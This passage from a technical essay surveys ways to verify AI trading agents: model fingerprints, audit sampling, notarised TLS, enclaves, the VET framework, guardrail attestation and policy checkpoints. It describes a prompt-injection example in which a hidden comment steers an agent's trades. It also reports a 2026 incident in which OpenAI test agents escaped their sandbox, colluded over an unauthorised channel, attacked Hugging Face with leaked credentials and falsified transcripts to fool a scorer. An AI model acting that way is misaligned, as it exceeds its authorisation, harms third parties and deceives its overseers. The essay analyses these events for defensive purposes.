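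With two providers and RepOps, re-execution uses less than ten times as much compute in total as an ordinary run. Arun and colleagues compared this with cryptographic proofs that required at least 10,000 times as much compute as the original computation. Sable and FlashProve have since reduced the overhead of proofs to between 40 and 100 times, so re-execution still uses less compute, but by a much smaller margin.

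Yao and colleagues set a tolerance for each operation because honest results can differ. They calculate the largest rounding error that standard arithmetic permits, and they also measure how much results differ across four types of GPU. For transformers, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. Tight limits matter because a cheat can hide changes within loose ones. The researchers attacked their own system by adding small errors to its intermediate results. Under the theoretical limits, up to 2.4% of the attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. None succeeded under limits based on the measured differences, even when the researchers tripled those limits.

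A referee can settle a dispute under the theoretical limits by calculation, but the measured limits require a small committee to vote on the disputed operation, and most of its members have to be honest. A lone honest challenger can still find the operation but might then lose the vote.

### Comparing activations and tokens

An auditor who only wants to know whether the provider used the right model can compare some activations from the provider's model, the numbers it calculates on the way to its answer, with those from her own copy of the right model. They don't have to match exactly, because the activations of two different models differ by far more than rounding would cause.

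Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, turn this into a compact fingerprint. After every 32 tokens, the provider takes the vector from the model's last layer, which has 4,096 numbers in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, and selects the 128 largest. Rounding affects large values less than small ones. To save space, the provider doesn't store each value $v_i$ with its position $i$. It computes a polynomial $P$ with whole-number coefficients that satisfies

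$$P(i \bmod m) = v_i$$

for all 128 positions, where it chooses $m$ so that no two positions leave the same remainder. The coefficients and $m$ take up 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full vectors of 32 tokens.

The auditor runs the finished text through her own copy of the model and compares the 128 values. She can process all the tokens at once, which is much faster than generating them one by one. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that used TOPLOC while training a model on other people's computers, reports a speed-up of up to 100 times.

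A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. In the usual 16-bit format, the provider fails the check if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

| Comparison with the auditor's run | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model, different GPUs | at most 20 |
| Same model, different attention software | at most 28 |
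| Limit for passing | 38 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid the topic of poverty | at least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| Different model | at least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false positives and no false negatives. They chose the limits after studying the errors in their honest runs, so it isn't surprising that all of those runs passed. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is more reassuring. They expect smaller changes, such as a slight edit to the prompt or a little extra training, to be harder to catch, and they found only a narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model.

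The check starts from the finished text, which is a more serious weakness for the investor. A provider can generate the reply with a cheap model, run it once through the expensive one, and submit a valid fingerprint. Likewise, the fund could type "sell" by hand and get the fingerprint from the genuine model. *INTELLECT-2* therefore adds a separate check on how the provider sampled its tokens.

*DiFR* (2025) checks the tokens themselves. The provider and the auditor use the same random seed, and the auditor calculates which token her own copy of the model would pick at each position. An honest provider's tokens should nearly always match. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished 4-bit copies of a model from the original with an AUC above 0.999, which means that a random sample from a 4-bit copy would look more suspicious than a random sample from the original more than 99.9% of the time.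 The investor can't tell from the AUC how many honest replies would fail at a particular cut-off. A trading decision may also depend on a single word, and a forged "sell" would stand out if the model strongly preferred "buy", but not if the two were nearly tied.

### How many calls to check

Auditors can save money by checking only a random sample of calls. If a fraction $f$ of the fund's calls is false and the auditor checks $k$ of them at random, and every check is reliable, the fund escapes with probability

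$$(1-f)^k$$

With $f = 0.01$ and $k = 300$, this is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. So 300 checks will probably expose a fund that cheats on one call in a hundred, whether it makes thousands of calls or millions. The fund has to commit to all its calls before the auditor chooses which ones to check, because otherwise it could cheat only on the others.

The same sample would probably miss a single false decision, even one with serious consequences. The trading agent in the earlier example makes about 1,640 decisions a quarter, and if only one of them is false, 300 checks have an 18% chance of including it.

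A penalty can make up for low odds of detection if the fund cares only about money. Suppose a false trade earns the fund $G$, which it loses if the auditor catches it, along with a fine $P$. At an 18% chance of detection, cheating doesn't pay as long as

$$0.18\,P > 0.82\,G$$

so the fine must be at least about four and a half times the gain. The investor would also need to know that the fund could pay it. No fine helps if the act is irreversible and the damage is larger than anything the fund owns.

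*Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues, 2025) describes a general protocol based on random checks. The worker hashes its intermediate results into a Bloom filter, a compact table that shows whether an item is definitely absent or probably present. A verifier recomputes a random share $\delta$ of the results and looks them up. In the paper's example, the worker adds up a list of ten primes but guesses one of them. A verifier who checks five catches the guess half of the time, or slightly less if the filter wrongly reports the correct prime as present. The verifier also tests the filter with random hashes, because a worker could fill the whole table so that every lookup succeeds.

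The filter is useful against a lazy worker, but not against one who calculates all the primes correctly and then reports a false sum. To catch him, the verifier has to repeat the entire task. She does this with probability $\delta$, although Dallachiesa and colleagues call $\delta$ a confidence level. If she reruns a random 5% of the fund's decisions, she has a 95% chance of missing any particular false one.

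The auditor can also sample within a single run. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, several of them from the blockchain company Offchain Labs, have the provider commit to the model's weights in advance and to all the activations of each run. The auditor then picks one of the model's output values at random and checks it against the values that feed into it:

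$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation she picked, the $a_i$ are the activations it depends on, the $w_{ij}$ are the committed weights, and $\phi$ is a fixed function. She picks one of the $a_i$ at random, checks it in the same way, and repeats this until she reaches the input. A check at a single random place would often miss a substitution, because two models can behave almost identically in their early layers.

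For Llama-2-7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.4, while proving the same model's output with zkLLM took more than six minutes. The auditor receives about 3.4 megabytes and doesn't need a copy of the model, but she sees some of its weights and activations. In a test on 25 pieces of text, the method distinguished the chat version of Llama-2-7B from the base version at every layer. The researchers also tried to forge activations to fit a given output, and none of about 3.5 million paths through the forgeries came close to passing.

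This is good evidence against a provider that substitutes another model, but much weaker evidence against one that runs the right model and changes a single number. Llama 2 gives a score to each of 32,000 tokens. Suppose the fund raises the score for "sell" just above the score for "buy" and changes nothing else. A random path has a 1 in 32,000 chance of starting at the altered score. The auditor could always start at the winning token, but then the fund could lower the score for "buy" instead. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that one path catches some changes with probability at most $1/N$, where $N$ is the width of the widest layer, and they leave protection against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem.

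If each check catches a false call only with probability $d$, the fund's chance of going undetected rises to $(1-fd)^k$. At $d = 1/32{,}000$, even a fund that falsifies every call has about a 99% chance of going undetected through 300 checks. Arbitrum Foundation, which promotes a blockchain that Offchain Labs developed, argues that repeated checks and a real penalty are enough to deter a rational provider. This argument is plausible for a company that saves a fraction of a cent per call by using a cheaper model, but not for a fund that could make a fortune from one altered score.

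### How a notary certifies a web session

All these methods except the last require the auditor, or someone she relies on, to have the model's weights, and even the last requires whoever runs the model to cooperate. None of them works for a fund that sends its prompts to a closed model over the internet. Re-execution also fails for many tools, because a website may give a different price a second later. In these cases, the investor can ask for evidence that a particular server sent the reply the fund shows her.

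An ordinary web session over TLS provides no such evidence. The client and the server share secret keys, which each uses to check that the other's messages are authentic. The fund, as the client, could therefore write a reply itself, encrypt it and claim that it came from the server. The server proves its identity to the fund with a certificate when the session starts, but it doesn't sign the messages that follow.

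A notarised connection splits the client's side of the session between the fund and a notary. Grigor and colleagues do this with TLSNotary, an open-source protocol.

1. The fund opens a connection to the server. The fund and the notary jointly carry out the client's part of the key exchange, and each gets only a share of the secret keys.
2. They encrypt the request together by multi-party computation, a technique that lets two parties calculate a result without revealing their inputs to each other. The server sees a normal TLS session and needs no new software.
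3. The fund learns the plain text of the reply, but the notary doesn't. Because the fund never holds the complete keys while the session is open, it can't forge a message from the server.
4. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript of the session.
5. The fund reveals the parts it wants to show, such as the reply, and hides others, such as its password. The investor checks them against the commitment and the notary's signature.

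The investor can conclude that a server with this address received this request and sent this reply, but not that the reply is true or that it came from the advertised model. In tests by Grigor and colleagues, the calls to GPT-4o went to an endpoint run by the company RedPill, not by OpenAI. A notarised session with that endpoint certifies what RedPill sent, but the investor has to trust RedPill about which model generated it.

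She also has to trust the notary. If it colludes with the fund, together they hold the complete keys and can forge any reply. Grigor and colleagues consider this a weaker assumption than trust in an enclave, because an independent organisation could run the notary or several organisations could share the role. That is reasonable if the investor has a say in who runs it, since a notary on the fund's own server would give her no protection.

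### Routing a call through an enclave

A TEE proxy is a simpler alternative to a notary. It is a small program that runs in an enclave between the fund and the outside service, forwards each request, and signs a record of the reply. Like a notary, it doesn't need the service's cooperation, but it is much faster because it runs an ordinary TLS session by itself.

The proxy has to read everything it forwards, so someone who breaks the enclave's confidentiality can steal a password or a secret prompt even if they can't alter replies. Grigor and colleagues recommend using proxies for public data such as prices, and notarised connections for secrets. But public data can still be forged: if the fund runs the proxy on its own server and extracts the attestation key, as the TEE.fail researchers did, it can sign any price.

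### VET: an agent as a set of checkable parts

A single run of an agent may involve a model company, two price feeds and a calculator, each of which needs a different kind of evidence. VET, the framework that Grigor and colleagues published in December 2025, combines them. It starts from a definition of an agent as a pair

$$\mathcal{A} = (\mathrm{Core}, \mathcal{T})$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools the agent may use. Each tool takes a piece of text and returns another. The core is the language model, which reads the transcript so far and returns some text and a set of tool calls:

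$$\mathrm{Core}: \Sigma^* \to \Sigma^* \times \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{V}_{\mathrm{tool}} \times \Sigma^*)$$

Here $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all texts, $\mathcal{V}_{\mathrm{tool}}$ is the list of tool names, and $\mathcal{P}$ means that the core may return any number of calls. An output counts as authentic if it appears in some valid execution trace, either as the model's text or as the input to a tool. The fund's orders to the exchange are tool inputs, so this definition covers them.

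An Agent Identity Document lists the core and every tool, together with the information needed to check each one. For a model that the agent reaches over the internet, this includes the model's name, the server's address, the version of the notary protocol and the notary's public key. The agent's identity is a hash of the whole document:

$$\mathrm{ID}_{\mathcal{A}} = H(\mathrm{AID})$$

If the fund changes the model or the notary, the hash changes and the investor is dealing with a different agent.

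The document also specifies two small programs for each web service. One turns the agent's text into a web request, and the other extracts the answer from the response. The verifier runs these programs herself, so she can check that each request follows from the earlier steps without trusting the software on the fund's computer. But to do this check she needs to see the prompt, which contains the positions. Grigor and colleagues suggest that a zero-knowledge proof about the notarised transcripts could hide the positions, but they haven't built one.

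Their main theorem is that the evidence for the whole agent is complete and sound if the evidence for every component is. To prove soundness, suppose the verifier accepts an output that the agent never produced, although every step follows from the one before. Then at least one component's evidence must be false, which contradicts its soundness. If the evidence for step $i$ can be forged with probability $\varepsilon_i$, the chance of a forgery anywhere in the run is at most the sum of these probabilities, which stays tiny for a run of reasonable length.

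The theorem applies only to attackers that every component can resist:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\mathcal{A}} = \mathrm{Adv}_{\mathrm{Core}} \cap \bigcap_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \mathrm{Adv}_t$$

Here $\mathrm{Adv}_t$ is the class of attackers against which the evidence for tool $t$ is sound. If a notary attests to the model and an Intel enclave attests to the prices, the theorem does not cover a fund with a stolen Intel key. The fund can feed the genuine model an invented price and get a validly notarised decision to sell.

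### What notarisation costs

Grigor and colleagues timed calls to five models with a 500-byte request and a reply of about a kilobyte. They compared direct calls with calls through a TEE proxy and with notarised calls at the start and end of a 32-message session.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | First notarised call | 32nd notarised call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s (1.05×) | 3.30 s (1.51×) | 7.30 s (3.35×) |
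| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s (1.09×) | 2.46 s (1.37×) | 6.61 s (3.67×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s (1.02×) | 5.34 s (1.16×) | 8.86 s (1.93×) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s (1.00×) | 1.33 s (1.77×) | 5.94 s (7.89×) |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s (1.18×) | 1.59 s (1.77×) | 6.03 s (6.70×) |

The abstract describes the overhead of notarised calls as typically under three times, but by the 32nd message it exceeds that for four of the five models. The added time grows because each request to the model contains the whole conversation so far, and the joint encryption takes longer for longer transcripts. The added time doesn't depend on the size of the model. The 32nd call takes between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds longer than a direct call in every row of the table, so the ratio is higher for faster models. Over a 32-message session with Claude Haiku 4.5, the notarised calls took 136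 seconds, about 2.4 times as long as 32 direct calls at the speed in the table.

A notarised channel has a fixed capacity, and a larger one takes longer to prepare. When the researchers used one large channel for an entire session, preparing for six messages took almost ten seconds, and those messages used up the capacity. They then switched to a new channel for each message and prepared the next one while the model was still answering, which reduced the initial wait to about 1.5 seconds.

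Limits on how much data an agent can send through a notary are still a constraint for real agents. The public notary that the researchers tested accepts only 4 kilobytes of outgoing data per session, and their own notaries accept 64 kilobytes. A 4,000-token prompt is roughly 16 kilobytes of English text, so the fund couldn't use the public notary for it. The researchers suggest that agents summarise older parts of the conversation to keep requests short.

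### VeriTrade and the limits of its evidence

VeriTrade, the trading agent that Grigor and colleagues built to demonstrate VET, uses a TEE proxy for its two sources of market data. It uses notarised connections for its calls to the language model, because those calls contain a password and possibly a secret prompt. With this setup, a trading decision took 5.8 seconds on average over 20 runs, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through a TEE proxy. The difference hardly matters to an agent that trades a few times an hour.

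Each order comes with evidence for every step that led to it. To rely on that evidence, the investor has to trust the notary, Intel's hardware and the three outside services. She doesn't have to trust the fund's own program, but the fund can still mislead her in several ways that Grigor and colleagues acknowledge.

The fund may suppress outputs, and under VET's definition an output is authentic if some valid trace contains it. The fund can therefore still run the agent repeatedly and show only the decision it likes.

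VET also doesn't guarantee freshness, so the fund could submit last Tuesday's decision to sell, with valid signatures, as today's. The researchers propose adding timestamps or a random number from a public service that publishes a new one at regular intervals, which would serve the same purpose as a nonce.

The fund sees each decision before anyone else and can delay it. It could buy a security for its own account before submitting the agent's order, sell after the order raises the price, and still have flawless evidence for that order.

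The scheme also fails if someone steals the notary's signing key or the notary colludes with the fund. Running the notary in an enclave makes theft harder, and it added only 12% to the total time of a 32-message session. Splitting the role among several organisations would prevent any one of them from forging a session alone, but this remains future work.

The investor could also run the notary herself. She wouldn't see the fund's prompts or the model's replies, and the fund couldn't forge a session without her help. She would also know when each session took place, so the fund couldn't pass off an old decision as a new one. But her computer would have to be online for every call the agent makes, and her signature would mean little to an outsider who suspects her of colluding with the fund.

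## Correct execution and acceptable conduct

Suppose a proof shows that the agreed model made all of the fund's decisions, and notarised connections show that the news and prices reached it unaltered. The agent reads a genuine news page about a small mining company. Somebody has posted a comment under the article, in white text on a white background, telling any AI system to treat the company as an urgent buy. The model follows the instruction and orders the shares, which aren't on the forbidden list and don't exceed the position limit. Every check on the investor's screen succeeds, even though the agent has bought her a stake in a worthless mine.

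Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, point out that this makes no visible change to the model, so the usual software engineering defences, such as code review and testing, don't apply. A proof of the model's output doesn't help either, because the model computed that output correctly from the text it was given.

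Three claims about an agent's action can each be true without the others: that the agreed program ran correctly, that the action was authorised, and that it was right. An action is authorised if it satisfies the rules that apply to it, such as the mandate. It is right if the investor would still have wanted it if they had known all the facts.

| What happens | Did the agreed program run correctly? | Was the action authorised? | Was it right? |
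|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden comment persuades the agent to buy worthless but permitted shares | Yes | Yes | No |
| The comment persuades it to buy a forbidden share, and the program never checks the list | Yes | No | No |
| The fund discards the agent's order and types in a better one that obeys the mandate | No | Yes | Yes, as a trade |
| A company collapses, and the agent sells its shares faster than the mandate allows | Yes | No | Probably |

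### Proof-of-Guardrail

Many developers try to prevent bad actions with a guardrail, a program that inspects an agent's inputs and outputs and blocks anything harmful. Remote users must rely on the developer's claim that the guardrail is running. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), most of them from the company Sahara AI, use attestation to give users better evidence.

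They tested their design with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages on its owner's behalf. A public wrapper program contains the guardrail and passes the agent's inputs and outputs through it. The wrapper runs in one of Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which measures it at the start. The developer's private part, such as a secret prompt, enters afterwards and stays hidden. When a user sends a message $x$ and gets a reply $r$, the enclave can supply an attestation document that contains

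$$d = H(x, r)$$

The user compares the measurement with the public code and recomputes the hash. On Telegram, users could ask the agent for this document before relying on its advice.

Jin and colleagues also allow a version in which $d$ covers only the reply. The investor should refuse this version, because "Yes, this is within the mandate" could then be a genuine, guarded reply to a different question.

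In 210 attempts, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the attestation document or the reply, and verification failed every time. Hashes and signatures are designed to catch such changes, so the result mainly confirms that the researchers put the system together correctly. Replies took 34% longer on average than without an enclave. In one test, the agent needed 2.8 seconds to write a reply instead of 2.1, and producing the attestation took another tenth of a second. The rent rose 18.5-fold, from about 1 cent an hour to 19 cents, because the enclave has to hold an operating system and all the guardrail's software in memory. The higher rent is still only about $140 a month.

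The agent's model, GPT-5.1, and the guardrail's model, Llama Guard 3, ran on outside services. The attestation therefore covers the program that called Llama Guard, but not the computation that produced the verdict. A valid proof shows a user that the filter was in use, but the filter was rather unreliable. In the test, Llama Guard missed 46% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were harmless.

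A dishonest developer can search for false advice that the guardrail will let through. Users can check the guardrail's measurement only if its code is public, which lets the developer test different wordings on a private copy. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers in this way and still shows them a valid proof that the guardrail ran. They warn developers not to advertise such a proof as a proof of safety, and advise users to demand guardrails that researchers have publicly attacked and evaluated. This would exclude weak guardrails, but a determined developer could still search for a way past a good one.

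The private part of the agent could also attack the wrapper from inside. If it can run commands in the enclave, it may be able to switch off the guardrail after the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only prompts, not code, from the developer.

### Proving the checkpoint instead of the judgement

Llama Guard classifies messages by their meaning, and clever wording can make it misclassify them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues for symbolic guardrails, which apply fixed rules, because training a model to behave well makes violations less likely but can't rule them out.

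o1Labs makes a similar argument about proofs. Nobody can prove cryptographically that a trade was a good decision, but somebody can prove that it stayed within limits that a person had approved. In this design the agent may propose anything. Every order goes to a checkpoint, which applies the policy and refuses whatever fails. Let $a_i$ be an order, $s_i$ the facts that the checkpoint looks up, such as the current holdings, and $P$ the policy. The proof then covers the statement

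$$P(a_i, s_i) = 1 \quad \text{for every order } i \text{ that the checkpoint released}$$

Because the model doesn't appear in this statement, the fund can use a closed model, whose output it could never prove. $P$ is a short program that takes little compute to prove. The hidden comment could still make the agent buy mining shares, but only up to the position limit, and it could not make it buy a forbidden stock.

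An agent may also delegate work to other agents. o1Labs proposes combining all the agents' evidence into one receipt using recursive proofs, which prove that earlier proofs passed verification. The investor would check a single proof for the whole quarter. The proposal has no reported tests, but two groups published prototypes of related systems in 2026.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, design a proof that one particular request satisfies a policy. The public part of the statement is

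$$x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t)$$

where $id$ identifies the agent, $h_q$ is a hash of the request, $h_c$ is a hash of the circumstances, $pid$ identifies the version of the policy, $n$ is a nonce and $t$ is the time. The request itself and the agent's private data stay hidden. Without $h_q$, the fund could get approval for ten shares and attach it to an order for ten thousand. Without $pid$, it could prove compliance with last year's looser mandate.

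Their prototype took 352 milliseconds to produce a proof and 309 to check it, including the time to start the software. It leaves out the circumstances and the policy version, which the design includes, and replaces the detailed request with the hash of a plan. The circuit has only 531 constraints, while a single SHA-256 hash, which the design applies to the plan, normally takes tens of thousands in this kind of circuit. The prototype therefore probably computes the hash outside the proof. If so, the proof doesn't show that the plan behind the hash is the one that passed the policy. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández acknowledge that nobody independent has audited the circuit.

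The "proof" in Rhodes and Kang's system is a signed record, not a mathematical proof. A gateway approves or refuses each action, a separate component carries out the approved ones, and a recorder signs every event and links the events in a hash chain. A validator then checks that a prior approval covered each action, that no action followed a refusal, and that nobody altered the chain. Rhodes and Kang, who work at AlphaBitCore, intend the system for regulated firms. FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, added a section on generative AI, including agents, to its annual report in December 2025.

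On one machine, the prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, which hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for its model. The researchers ran 10,000 trials of each kind of attack, injecting unapproved actions and altering records, and the validator rejected every one. They note that it does so by construction. The unapproved actions in these trials were in the record that the validator read, and it could not have rejected an action that never reached the recorder.

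The investor has a more basic problem with this design, because its guarantee depends on the gateway and recorder being honest. If the fund runs both, the certificate is only the fund's signature on its own account of events. She would want to have them run in an enclave or have the broker run them.

### When a checkpoint gives false assurance

A checkpoint can't stop an order that never reaches it. Rhodes and Kang include this possibility in their security bound. The chance that an attacker gets a valid certificate for a run that broke the rules is at most

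$$\mathrm{negl} + \varepsilon_{tc} + \varepsilon_{dep} + \varepsilon_{clock}$$

The first term is the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography. The others are the chances that an action goes unrecorded ($\varepsilon_{tc}$), that a run depends on an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock fails. Better cryptography does not reduce these three, and $\varepsilon_{tc}$ is probably the largest in practice.

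To keep it small, Rhodes and Kang give only one component the credentials for making changes, and that component must get a signed receipt from the recorder before it acts. The investor could likewise insist that only the attested checkpoint hold the credentials for her account. The fund could still trade ahead of her through another account, but it couldn't spend her money without going through the checkpoint unless somebody stole the credentials.

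There is also a gap between approval and action. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that a valid proof of authorisation does not imply

$$q_{\mathrm{exec}} = q_{\mathrm{auth}}$$

where $q_{\mathrm{auth}}$ is the request that passed and $q_{\mathrm{exec}}$ is the one that the system carried out. Ethereum's draft standard for confidential policy verdicts closes this gap for actions on a blockchain. The contract that carries out an action first recomputes its hash from the action itself, compares it with the hash in the proof, and does everything in one transaction. A broker could offer the same protection by checking the proof before it places the order.

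Even the correct order can become a violation if circumstances change. Suppose the limit is 100 shares, the fund holds 80, and two orders for 15 arrive at the same moment. Each passes because it alone would bring the total to 95, but together they bring it to 110. The checkpoint has to take the orders one at a time and count the first as filled when it checks the second. Rhodes and Kang therefore require a fixed sequence for any two actions that affect the same resource.

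The policy may not match what its authors intended. A forbidden list may name a company's shares but omit options on them, or an investment fund that holds little else. The agent could then buy the options and still produce a valid proof, with no bug in the circuit. o1Labs recommends that people approve the exact compiled policy that the checkpoint enforces, not a plain-language summary. This prevents anyone from switching the rules during translation, but the investor, or an expert she hires, then has to read code and notice that the list omits options.

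Someone checking a proof can't read the policy behind it if the policy is secret. Card companies hide their fraud rules because publishing them would show thieves how to avoid them. Ethereum's draft lets a company prove that an action passed a set of rules it has committed to, without revealing the rules. The draft warns that "Zero knowledge proves execution, not judgment". A company could commit to a policy that allows everything, and all its proofs would verify. Letting an auditor later check the rules against the commitment partly addresses this. An agent whose request fails can't tell whether the rule was harsh or the company misapplied a fair one.

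Finally, the checkpoint needs correct information. Suppose the mandate caps each holding at \$1 million and a share costs \$100. If the checkpoint receives a false price of \$50, it will let the fund buy 20,000 shares, which are worth \$2 million. Notarising the connection wouldn't help if the website had the wrong price. The checkpoint should also get facts such as whether a security is a government bond from the broker or another source that the model can't influence. If it relied on the agent for them, the hidden comment on the news page could determine the answer.

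### Runs that nobody disclosed

A valid proof of one run gives no information about any other. Suppose the fund's manager wants to sell a share, but the model recommends selling in only one run out of ten. If the fund runs it twenty times, the chance of at least one recommendation to sell is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The fund shows the investor that run and deletes the rest. Replacing VET's notarised connections with stronger proofs would not remove this weakness.

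If every order from her account has to pass the checkpoint, and she only wants to know whether the mandate was followed, the discarded runs don't matter. They placed no orders, so they couldn't have breached the mandate. They matter a great deal if the fund claims that the model, not the manager, chose the trades, or if it advertises the agent's past results.

A counter helps reveal withheld runs if the system gives every run the next number and signs it. An investor who receives runs 1 to 57 and then 59 can ask what happened to 58. Rhodes and Kang's recorder and Ethereum's draft both number events or actions, but they require only that the numbers increase. The numbers must increase by exactly one for a gap to show that a run is missing. The system must also assign each number before the model runs, because a checkpoint that counts only orders would omit the nineteen discarded recommendations.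 The fund could still hide runs by withholding everything after run 57, resetting the counter by restarting an enclave from old data, or using a second enclave that starts its own count at 1.

A public log makes these tricks harder. The fund would post a commitment to the inputs of each run before the model starts, and anyone could count the logged runs. The TRACE project has a public append-only registry for its records, according to PyPI. The fund could still leave runs out of the log, so the log is much more useful if the broker rejects any order whose run was not logged beforehand. The fund could then log twenty runs and use only one, but the investor would see all twenty.

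Single-use keys prevent a different abuse, the reuse of one approval for several actions. In Ethereum's draft, each approval contains a nullifier, a serial number like those of Zcash's Orchard coins:

$$N = H(\text{domain}, \text{agent}, \text{action}, \text{number})$$

Here the domain identifies whoever maintains the policy. The contract accepts each nullifier $N$ only once. The proved program must itself compute $N$, because otherwise whoever issues the approvals could create many nullifiers for the same action.

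The investor could adapt this idea to limit runs as well. For each trading decision, the fund would first commit to the prompt, and she would then send a single-use token that determines the model's random seed. An exactly reproducible model always gives the same reply when the weights, prompt and seed are the same, so the fund would gain nothing by running it again. The fund would have to commit before learning the seed, because otherwise it could try different prompts on its own copy of an open model and commit to the one that produced the answer it wanted. The investor or someone else outside the fund would have to keep the list of used tokens. This doesn't work for a closed model unless its provider lets customers fix the seed and guarantees reproducible replies.

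### The break-in at Hugging Face

The threat can also come from the agents rather than the fund. In July 2026, agents attacked the environment in which they ran, although the host was apparently honest. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had meant to isolate the agents, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents began escaping onto the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

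METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task.

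OPAQUE argues for attested records because written policies and sandbox settings don't prove "which controls remained in force", Infosecurity Magazine reports. Such records could also have identified the models involved, one of the facts METR wants investigators to establish after such an incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But OpenAI has itself disclosed which safeguards were off, and the records would have confirmed a configuration that the company had chosen.

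Evidence of correct execution would have been even less useful. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone swapped or altered the models, so proofs that each model reply was computed correctly would presumably have passed verification throughout the attack.

A policy checkpoint would have depended on the agents being unable to bypass it. OpenAI had controls on the agents' internet access, but the agents got around them through a previously unknown flaw in a service meant to give them limited access to software. A checkpoint with the same flaw could have produced valid proofs for every request it evaluated, while the requests that went around it left no proof. At Hugging Face, the agents used credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. The credentials were genuine, but their owners had not authorised these requests. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández make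 the more general point that establishing an agent's identity does not establish that a particular request is permitted.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale, to deceive the automated scorer that graded their tests. An enclave alone would not have prevented this, because the threat came from the program, not the machine's operator. If the agents could feed the recorder false entries, the hardware would have signed them. A recorder outside the agents' reach, like the separate ledger that Dai and colleagues used in their experiments, would have provided better evidence.

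Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether it had been affected by the attack, and realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. Attested records at OpenAI could have confirmed whose agents they were, but only after somebody suspected a connection and compared the records with Hugging Face's logs.

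METR also wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. A signed record of the agents' actions could preserve evidence, but researchers would need access to the training data and the models to answer these questions.

OpenAI had warning signs before the break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents under test but advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline and added restrictions, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, the day before the agents began the activity that led them to Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Attestation would have made those signals harder to dispute afterwards,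 but OpenAI's account does not suggest that the staff who received them doubted they were genuine.

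## Whether proofs should replace trusted hardware

The danger at Hugging Face came from the agents, but the investor still worries mainly about the host. She can ask the fund for an attestation report or a proof, and some advocates of proofs think she should stop accepting hardware attestation altogether. Their argument depends on five premises.

1. The relying party cannot trust the host.
2. Attestation rests on a vendor's secret key and on hardware that may be in the host's hands.
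3. A sound proof needs no such secret.
4. The statement that somebody can prove is the one that matters to her.
5. The cost is bearable.

If all five are true, anyone who relies on an enclave is taking an avoidable risk. But whether they are true varies a lot between agents.

### Suspecting the host

Many people have good reason to trust their host. A cloud company that tampered with its customers' programs would risk its whole business for a small gain, and a contract costs less than either proofs or trusted hardware.

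However, a contract deters only a host that expects to be caught breaking it. Even an honest host may be legally required to keep users' data. According to an Ars Technica report that SoylentNews reposted, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve the logs of all ChatGPT users, including deleted chats. Even if those users were right to trust OpenAI's intentions, that wouldn't have protected them from the order.

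A host also consists of many people. Schneier describes enclaves as a way to separate who runs a chip from who secures it. A company that worries only about rogue administrators gets most of what it needs from that separation and has little reason to want proofs. The investor has more reason to want them, because the fund itself would profit from deceiving her.

### The vendor's key

Somebody has to guard an attestation key, and Amazon or Intel will probably do it better than a trading fund or a start-up would. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a defence of enclaves, points out that the messaging app Signal uses them for contact discovery and that they build 40% of Ethereum's blocks. Such use shows that engineers find enclaves useful, but not that the keys are safe. The TEE.fail attack worked against BuilderNet, one of these block builders.

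If the investor insists on a machine in a large cloud company's building, the fund no longer has physical access to it, but she still has to trust the vendor's handling of the root key, which she can't inspect.

### What a proof relies on instead

Some proof systems, such as KZG and Groth16, use a secret during setup. A bug like the one in Zcash's Orchard can also do as much damage as a stolen key.

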